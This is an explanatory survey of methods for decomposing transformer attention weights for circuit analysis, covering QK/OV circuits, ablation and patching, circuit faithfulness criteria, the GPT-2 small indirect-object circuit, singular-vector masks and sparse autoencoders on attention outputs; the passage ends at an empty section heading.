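# Splitting transformer attention weights into learned subcomponents for circuit analysis

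## How attention weights work and what a circuit explanation claims

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Some of them study attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text inside a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Each attention layer uses four matrices of numbers, called weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. For several years, researchers mostly explained attention in terms of units built into the architecture, such as whole attention heads. Since 2025, researchers have used a group of methods called parameter decomposition to split the weight matrices into many simple learned pieces. They then remove pieces to find out which ones the model needs for a given input.

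### From tokens to attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns each token a vector, and every later layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream computes nothing; layers read from it with one matrix and add to it with another. Attention layers, which move information between positions, alternate with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at a position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. These scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

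An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. Each head has its own slice of the query, key, value and output matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position, and then a score for each pair of positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

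Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In a model that predicts text from left to right, position $i$ can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Over those positions the head applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head sums the value vectors, weighted by the pattern, and the output matrix maps the result back into the residual stream: $h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

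Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. Substituting their definitions leaves two matrix products:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The second, the OV circuit, determines what information the head moves from there. (Some papers write $W_Q W_K^\top$ for the first because they store the matrices transposed.) The products are better to study than the four individual matrices, which are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling every number in $W_V$ and halving every number in $W_O$ would not change the head's behaviour. More generally, neither would inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two. A single row of $W_V$ could therefore be quite different in a model with identical behaviour.

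A toy example shows the arithmetic for a head applied to the text "old dog", with a residual stream of three numbers. The first is 1 for an adjective, the second is 1 for a noun, and the third starts at 0, so "old" is $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ and "dog" is $x_2 = (0,1,0)$. Queries, keys and values have length 1, with $W_Q = (0,2,0)$, $W_K = (1,0,0)$, $W_V = (1,0,0)$ and $W_O$ the column $(0,0,3)$. At "dog" the query is 2. The keys are 1 at "old" and 0 at "dog", so the scores are 2 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The values are 1 and 0, so their weighted sum is 0.88, and the head adds $(0,0,2.64)$ to the stream at "dog". The third number there now indicates that an adjective came before "dog". The products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ each have one nonzero entry. In $W_{QK}$ it is a 2 in the noun row and adjective column, and in $W_{OV}$ it is a 3 that maps the adjective number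 to the third slot.

The same head's behavior makes less sense at "old". The query is 0, so the score is 0, but the softmax depends only on how scores compare with one another. With only one position available, it puts all the weight on "old" itself, and the head writes $(0,0,3)$, more than it wrote at "dog". In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) break a score into a sum of query-side and key-side terms. They can do this because the score is bilinear, meaning linear in each of the two residual-stream vectors while the other stays fixed. They also acknowledge that this does not explain the attention pattern itself, because every position competes with the rest. The alternative is to record the pattern once and hold it constant, which makes the head's output a linear function of the stream. This makes the OV circuit much simpler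 to study but doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

In the equations so far, word order matters only because a token cannot attend to later positions. Models need more information about order than that. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes rotary position encoding (RoPE), introduced in *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), as the most common way to provide it in standard attention. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. The rotations affect the dot product only through their difference, so the score becomes $q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. For example, if a query and a key are both $(1,0)$ and the speed is one radian per token, then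 before division by $\sqrt{d}$, neighbouring tokens score $\cos 1 \approx 0.54$ and tokens three apart score $\cos 3 \approx -0.99$, wherever they are in the text. This complicates circuit analysis because a head with RoPE has a separate QK matrix, $W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K$, for every distance.

### Rank-one matrices and superposition

Both products in the toy head have rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. A rank-one matrix is the outer product $uv^\top$ of two vectors, and on any input $x$ it computes $uv^\top x = (v \cdot x)\,u$. It measures how much of the direction $v$ the input contains and writes that amount of the direction $u$.

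Real heads do far more, even in a small model. The main language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and heads of size 128. The OV product of one head can therefore have rank 128, and it can be written as a sum of 128 rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways. Even the two-by-two identity matrix equals $e_1e_1^\top + e_2e_2^\top$ for the two coordinate directions and equals the same kind of sum for any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors. Singular value decomposition, the textbook method, chooses among these sums by requiring perpendicular directions and ordering them by size. This is a convention of algebra, and there is a particular reason to doubt that a trained network follows it.

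The reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store features in too few dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were active most of the time, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important of five features and dropped the others. When they were rarely active, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one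 direction picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's activity. This interference does little harm as long as the two features seldom occur together, and the network's nonlinear steps can filter out part of it.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. If they do carry over, a matrix that acts on features in superposition may perform more separate operations than it has rows or columns, and the directions it reads will overlap. Methods that learn subcomponents (rank-one pieces that sum approximately to a weight matrix) allow for this by permitting more pieces than the matrix has dimensions.

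### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit explanation claims that a specific part of a model is responsible for a specific behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as a graph whose nodes are terms in its computation, such as neurons or attention heads, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, one ablates everything outside it.

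Ablation means removing or scaling down a part of the model to see whether the output changes. Zero ablation sets the part's output to 0, but 0 is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the part's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only what varies across those prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes. Parameter decomposition applies ablation to weights by multiplying a piece of a matrix by a number between 0 and 1.

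Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure that uses two prompts differing in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about the landmark. Patching components that only register English grammar, or the fact that the sentence is about a place, should have no effect, because both prompts share those properties. For the same reason, the result is not evidence about behaviour on other kinds of prompts.

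The direction of the patch affects what researchers can learn from it. Patching from a corrupted prompt into a clean one (noising) shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, and patching from clean into corrupted (denoising) shows which are sufficient to restore it. If a component's output is correct only when two earlier components, A and B, are both correct, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so the researcher finds both, but denoising one at a time restores nothing. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising one at a time finds neither.

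### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

That last case, where either of two parts can do the job alone, is the main reason a circuit can look right but leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to guard against this and related errors. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F$ a measure of average performance on the task.

The circuit is faithful if it performs like the model on its own, that is, if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. It is complete if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

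$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small,}$$

where $\setminus K$ stands for ablating the parts in $K$. After the removal of any subset from both circuit and model, the two should still behave alike. And the circuit is minimal if it contains no dead weight: for every part $v$ in $C$ there is some set $K$ of other parts such that, once $K$ is gone, removing $v$ as well makes a large difference to $F$.

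Suppose a model has two separate routes to the same answer, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which is enough on its own, and a researcher has found only $C_1$. Let $F$ be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

| Parts removed | Performance of circuit $C_1$ | Performance of circuit $C_1 \cup C_2$ | Performance of model $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Route 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both routes | does not apply | 0 | 0 |

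With nothing removed, $C_1$ matches the model exactly, so it is faithful. Removing route 1 from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works through route 2. The gap is 1, the largest possible, so $C_1$ fails the completeness test. The union of the two routes passes in every row. It is also minimal, although showing that any part of route 1 matters requires removing route 2 first.

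This kind of redundancy does occur in trained models. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over a name-copying task when the usual heads were removed. In Heimersheim and Nanda's experience, such compensation tends to be partial, so a drop in performance is usually still visible. Automated searches for circuits make the problem worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that a search that selects for faithfulness and small size is likely to discard the second route, because the circuit scores just as well without it.

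Completeness also takes a lot of computation to check. A circuit of 30 parts has more than a billion subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample, which may miss the subsets that would show the circuit is incomplete. Chen and colleagues instead remove the whole circuit from the model and measure how far performance falls, which takes less computation. In the two-route model, removing $C_1$ doesn't lower performance, which shows that the circuit leaves something out. But this test can also miss omissions. Where a behaviour needs two parts together, removing either one destroys it, so a circuit that lists only one of them passes. That circuit would fail on faithfulness, which is a good reason to always report faithfulness alongside the removal test.

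### Where to divide the weights

All of these tests take the list of parts as given. They can show that a circuit built from heads is missing a head, but not that heads were the right unit. Explaining attention therefore also requires a way to divide the weights into parts, and evidence that the division reflects the model's own structure and not the analyst's choice. A network's parameters are one long list of numbers with no obvious boundaries, and the divisions that engineers introduced, such as heads and neurons, do not always match single computations. Bushnaq and colleagues propose that good candidates for a model's own mechanisms would add up to its weights, and that each would be as simple as possible. Only a few would matter on any given input, so one could ablate all the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. They add in a footnote that one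 would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

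## Whole attention heads as the unit of explanation, 2021 to 2024

Attention heads are the simplest units to try because the architecture already separates them, and a researcher can remove one and leave the rest running. Elhage and colleagues built their 2021 framework around heads and described how heads in different layers combine. An earlier head writes to the residual stream, and a later head reads the result when computing its queries, keys or values. What they called query and key composition change where the later head attends, while value composition changes what it moves. The circuits that researchers found this way are now mostly of historical interest, although newer papers still use the best-known ones as test cases. Those circuits come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

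### The indirect-object circuit

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually ranks "Mary", the indirect object, above "John" as the next word. Wang and colleagues chose this behaviour because a simple rule produces it: find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one left. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates and measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task and model, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because an answer there counts as right only when the correct name scores higher than every other token.

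To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a technique they named path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it can't separate the head's direct effect on some later part from effects that pass through other heads. Path patching isolates the direct effect of one head (the sender) on a later part of the model (the receiver) with four runs:

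1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on a prompt from the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save those activations too.
3. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its value from the first run, except the sender, which gets its value from the second. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt again, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

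The MLPs recompute freely in the third run, so a "direct" path can still go through them. Wang and colleagues first took the final residual stream as the receiver and found a few late heads with large effects. They then took those heads' queries as the receiver and continued backward through the model. They ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where they attend in the example | Effect |
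|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | From the token after the first "John" to that "John" | Record which token came before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name repeats, and where |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last position to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
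| Name mover | 3 | From the last position to "Mary" | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last position to "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

They checked these roles separately. For example, they passed name tokens through the OV matrices of the name movers and converted the results into logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal from the S-inhibition heads is mostly a pointer to a position. Reversing the information about where "John" first appeared, while keeping the name itself, took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". Keeping the position information but substituting a random name lowered the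 difference only to 2.45.

The circuit did well on two of the three criteria that Wang and colleagues set, faithfulness and minimality, but less well on completeness. On its own, it reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Every head also accounted for at least 1% of that difference once they had removed a suitable set of other heads, which is a low bar but shows that none was irrelevant. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly, but when the researchers picked heads one by one to widen the gap between the two, it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But random removals were enough to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so judging by faithfulness alone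 would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

The circuit did lead to one useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

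Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph of connections between heads and MLPs and works from output to input. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the output probabilities move from the full model's, using KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which need a later year, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On the indirect-object task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very small. Conmy and colleagues also warn that the hand-found circuits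 they used to evaluate ACDC probably include unnecessary connections and lack some important ones.

A published circuit is an even less reliable reference for evaluating an automated researcher that is a language model, because a model trained on text about the circuit can describe it without discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical" heads reported for GPT-2 small and wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

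### Why heads are awkward units

A head can have more than one job. The induction heads in the circuit were an early sign of this. On repeated random text they help predict the token that followed last time, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the matrices of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the three name movers, into singular directions. One direction gave names positive values, averaging 3.52, and action words such as "went" and "gave" negative values, averaging −4.44. Another also responded to names, but more strongly at first mention, with "Kevin" scoring 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. A third responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a prompt than to later ones. The first two may be parts of one job, since both distinguish names from other words. The descriptions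 of all three directions are also based on activations, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each direction causes.

Conversely, several heads can share one job. In the indirect-object circuit, three heads copy the name and four suppress the repeated one. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that such heads can do together what none does alone. They gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one missing, and had it predict the missing object. By setting the output of one S-inhibition head, they could steer name mover 9.9 to the first or last object, but not reliably to those in between. Setting the outputs of three such heads together let them reach the middle objects too. With three objects, choosing the settings according to the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The method began to fail at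 about ten objects. A description of any one of these heads would not explain how the model represents positions in the middle of the list.

A different difficulty is that backup heads can compensate when other heads are removed. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the name. They kept the eight strongest as backup name movers, but only four of these closely resembled name movers before the damage. Two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The negative name movers also changed, and one of them started to help. Researchers now often call this compensation self-repair. Because of it, ablating a head measures the loss after the other heads have adjusted, which can be far less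 than the head normally contributes. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they left the question open.

### Scores that depend on the ablation method

The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit also depends on seemingly minor choices about how to ablate. Wang and colleagues ablated heads rather than connections, replaced the heads' outputs with averages, and treated each token position separately. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these choices one at a time and measured what share of the full model's logit difference the circuit recovered.

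| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher; the median was well over 100% with separate token positions |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though for connections the drop was not statistically significant |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher with each increase |
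| Test only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the other name comes first |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The score for connections is the most troubling because this version tests Wang and colleagues' hypothesis most directly. They had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. A score above 100% is also a failure to match the full model, because it means that the ablated model prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

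The order of averaging can change the score greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives $2/2.05$, or about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000% for the two prompts, which average to about 538%. In real data, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but differs substantially from it on many individual prompts.

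Some of these choices have a right answer, since a claim about connections has to be tested on connections, but others depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, which outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit. Substituting an activation from another prompt preserves the information, so by that test the connection is unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had searched with the second method but scored the results against a reference circuit based on the first. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both, all three search algorithms they tried recovered the circuit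 perfectly.

The choice of ablation method also affects circuit search on real models. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery of the hand-made circuit and 0.5 is chance, ACDC scored 0.869 on the indirect-object task when it replaced activations with corrupted ones and 0.539 when it replaced them with zeros. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation method is reported too.

### Singular vectors inside a head

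If a head mixes several jobs, the next step is to split its matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top,$$

where $r$ is the rank, the $u_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each piece. In GPT-2 small, each head's QK and OV products are 768-by-768 matrices of rank 64, so each splits into 64 pieces.

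Merullo and colleagues used these pieces to find out how heads communicate. They started from the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the product is ordered so that what the earlier head writes meets what the later head reads. A high score means the two overlap. For whole heads in GPT-2 small, the score was mostly noise, and pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

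A whole-head score can hide a match between two pieces because it combines them with all the other pieces. Suppose two heads each have 64 equally strong pieces in 768 dimensions, one piece of the first head writes exactly the direction that one piece of the second reads, and all the others are random. The score for the two whole heads is then about 0.039, barely above the 0.036 expected for two unrelated heads. If each piece of the first head is instead scored separately against the second head, the matching piece gets 0.125 and the others get about 0.036.

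Merullo and colleagues saw the same pattern in the real weights. One piece of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the head's average, and the other S-inhibition heads had similar outliers. They call these low-rank links communication channels. To test them, they deleted one piece at a time and measured how much more 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the first occurrence of the repeated one. Deleting a head's highest-scoring piece generally reduced this preference by 7% to 14%, although head 7.3 showed little effect on its own. They also tried keeping only one piece in each S-inhibition head. The preference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the pieces with the highest composition scores, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A piece can therefore have the largest singular value in its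 matrix and contribute almost nothing to this behaviour.

The pieces also carried the positions of names, not the names themselves. A rank-one piece can write along only one line, so Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's output with points on that line. Moving one way along the line made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. However, the method found no outlying pieces for the key composition between previous-token and induction heads. It also cannot calculate clean query and key scores for models with rotary position encoding, because rotations come between the query and key matrices. And it depended heavily on a circuit that others had already worked out.

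Ahmad and colleagues (2025) removed some of that dependence by learning which pieces matter for a task. They decomposed the QK and OV products of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the MLP matrices, and gave each piece a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For the OV and MLP matrices, a masked piece receives a mixture of the activation $x$ from the real prompt and the activation $x'$ from a corrupted one:

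$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top \bigl(m_k x + (1 - m_k)\, x'\bigr)$$

At $m_k = 1$ the piece works normally, and at $m_k = 0$ it gets only the corrupted activation. In the QK products the mask simply scales the piece down, since mixing in corrupted scores before the softmax could produce misleading attention patterns. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p \,\Vert\, p_m\bigr) + \lambda \sum_k m_k,$$

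where $p$ and $p_m$ are the output probabilities of the original and masked models. The first term rewards matching the original, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards switching pieces off.

They tried this on the indirect-object task, the later-year task and a task that requires matching a pronoun to a name.

| Task | Pieces kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
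|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 4.8% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is good. Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the later-year task as minimal, but an exact match of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with that description. Several years can be correct for one prompt, so the masked model may often give a different valid answer, but we can't tell without an accuracy figure. On the indirect-object task, the high masks fell mostly in heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, usually on only a few pieces per head. The learned selection also matched the full model much better than selections made at random or by singular value, which agrees with Merullo and colleagues' findings. All of these 2025 results come from GPT-2 small, so they are not evidence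 about larger models.

### What singular vectors cannot separate

Even with learned masks, the pieces themselves come from a formula. The formula requires perpendicular directions, and a model's mechanisms may not be perpendicular. Suppose a matrix contains two equally strong mechanisms. They write in perpendicular directions $a_1$ and $a_2$, but they read from unit vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$ that are 60 degrees apart:

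$$W = a_1 b_1^\top + a_2 b_2^\top$$

The singular vectors on the reading side are proportional to $b_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 - b_2$, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. Each piece therefore mixes both mechanisms, so masking either piece changes both, and no setting of the two masks removes one mechanism while leaving the other intact.

Singular value decomposition also limits the number of pieces, because a matrix has exactly as many nonzero singular values as its rank. An OV product in GPT-2 small therefore yields at most 64 pieces. If a head uses superposition to perform more than 64 operations, some pieces must combine several of them.

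Singular value decomposition also uses only the weights. It ranks directions by how strongly the matrix would act on them, regardless of whether the model's activations ever contain those directions or whether later layers use the result. Learned masks take the model's behaviour into account, but only to choose among directions that the decomposition has already fixed. Ahmad and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest allowing the directions to shift. They also treat each matrix independently, so a mechanism that several heads share stays split into separate pieces.

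## Neurons and sparse features applied to attention, 2023 to 2025

From 2023, most researchers learned directions from activations on real text instead of calculating them from the weights. They started with MLP layers, whose neurons were an obvious unit for comparison. Attention layers have no equivalent unit and have been harder to explain.

### Why attention layers have no neurons

An MLP layer multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle. Because the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, the choice of coordinates matters. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get $(1,-1)$ again, so the rotated layer computes a different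 function. Training may therefore align features with individual neurons. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis.

Individual entries of a query, key or value vector have no special meaning, because no operation in an attention layer acts on them separately. The softmax is nonlinear, but each score it receives is a sum over all the entries of a query and a key. RoPE ties query and key entries into pairs, which removes some of the freedom to change coordinates, but applying the same rotation to a pair in both the queries and the keys still leaves every score unchanged.

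Neurons have a poor reputation even in MLP layers, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, argue that this is partly due to how earlier work measured neurons. They point out that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The athlete that the managers", which needs "like" and not "likes". Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With RelP, a better method of scoring each neuron's influence, they were also as small as circuits made of learned features. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost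 perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it.

That benchmark has only four sentence templates, but Arora and colleagues also traced a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. The group for the general idea of a state was the only one that did not change the top answer when they scaled it up or down.

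None of this explains why heads attend where they do, because RelP holds the attention weights constant.

### How sparse dictionaries work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own units. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$, called features, from a dictionary that usually has many more directions than $x$ has dimensions. In the basic version, training minimises

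$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, each $d_i$ has length 1, and $b$ and the $c_i$ are learned constants. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Other versions drop the second term and keep only the $K$ largest activations.

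Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions show how an encoder with a bias and a ReLU can undo superposition. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction gives 1 when that feature is active, 0.31 when either neighbour is, and −0.81 when either of the other two is. If the encoder subtracts 0.31 and applies ReLU, only the active feature keeps a nonzero value, 0.69, which rescaling restores to 1. This works because only one feature is active at a time.

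A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it stands in for the layer's computation, while an SAE describes only the result. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two on a model built so that the true parts of each MLP output are known. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and the average similarity between its directions and the true ones was 52.6% higher. The model was designed to have sparse parts, which both methods assume.

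### Dictionaries for attention outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on what attention heads produce. For each layer they took every head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the output matrix, and joined the sums end to end into one long vector. A feature can then spread across several heads. It is also easy to see which heads write it, because each feature direction splits into one slice per head. The share of head $k$ in feature $i$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

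$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

The evaluation measured how many SAE features were active at once, how much of the model's performance survived when the reconstruction replaced the real activations, and how many of 30 randomly chosen features a person could interpret. A performance score of 0% means the reconstruction did no better than replacing the activations with zeros, and 100% means it caused no drop in performance.

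| Model and layer | Average active features | Performance recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Only the Gemma result comes from a model with more than a billion parameters, and it is among the weaker results despite having far more active features.

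Kissane and colleagues then inspected the ten features most strongly tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks. The features of one such head, 10.2, suggested that it copies digits and also completes web addresses. The researchers tested this without the SAE and found that ablating the head hurt performance on both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

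The features also suggested why GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. Head 5.1 seemed to need at least two matching tokens to act, while head 5.5 needed only one. When the researchers took real examples with longer matches and shortened the matches to one token, head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

Kissane and colleagues' most useful result is about the indirect-object circuit, where Wang and colleagues had not determined what the position signal consists of. Three layer-5 features that mattered for the task responded to repeated names, depending on whether the name had earlier appeared before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues guessed that the signal records which side of "and" the name was on. To test this, they substituted attention outputs from prompts with different names and extra filler text, but with the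 repeated name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved just 43%. The hypothesis came from studying SAE features, but the test didn't depend on the SAE, so errors in its dictionary can't explain the result.

All of these results concern what attention heads write. For any feature, the researchers could also calculate how much each earlier position contributed, but only by holding the attention pattern fixed. They list QK circuits among the parts their work leaves unexplained.

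### Paired dictionaries for the QK circuit

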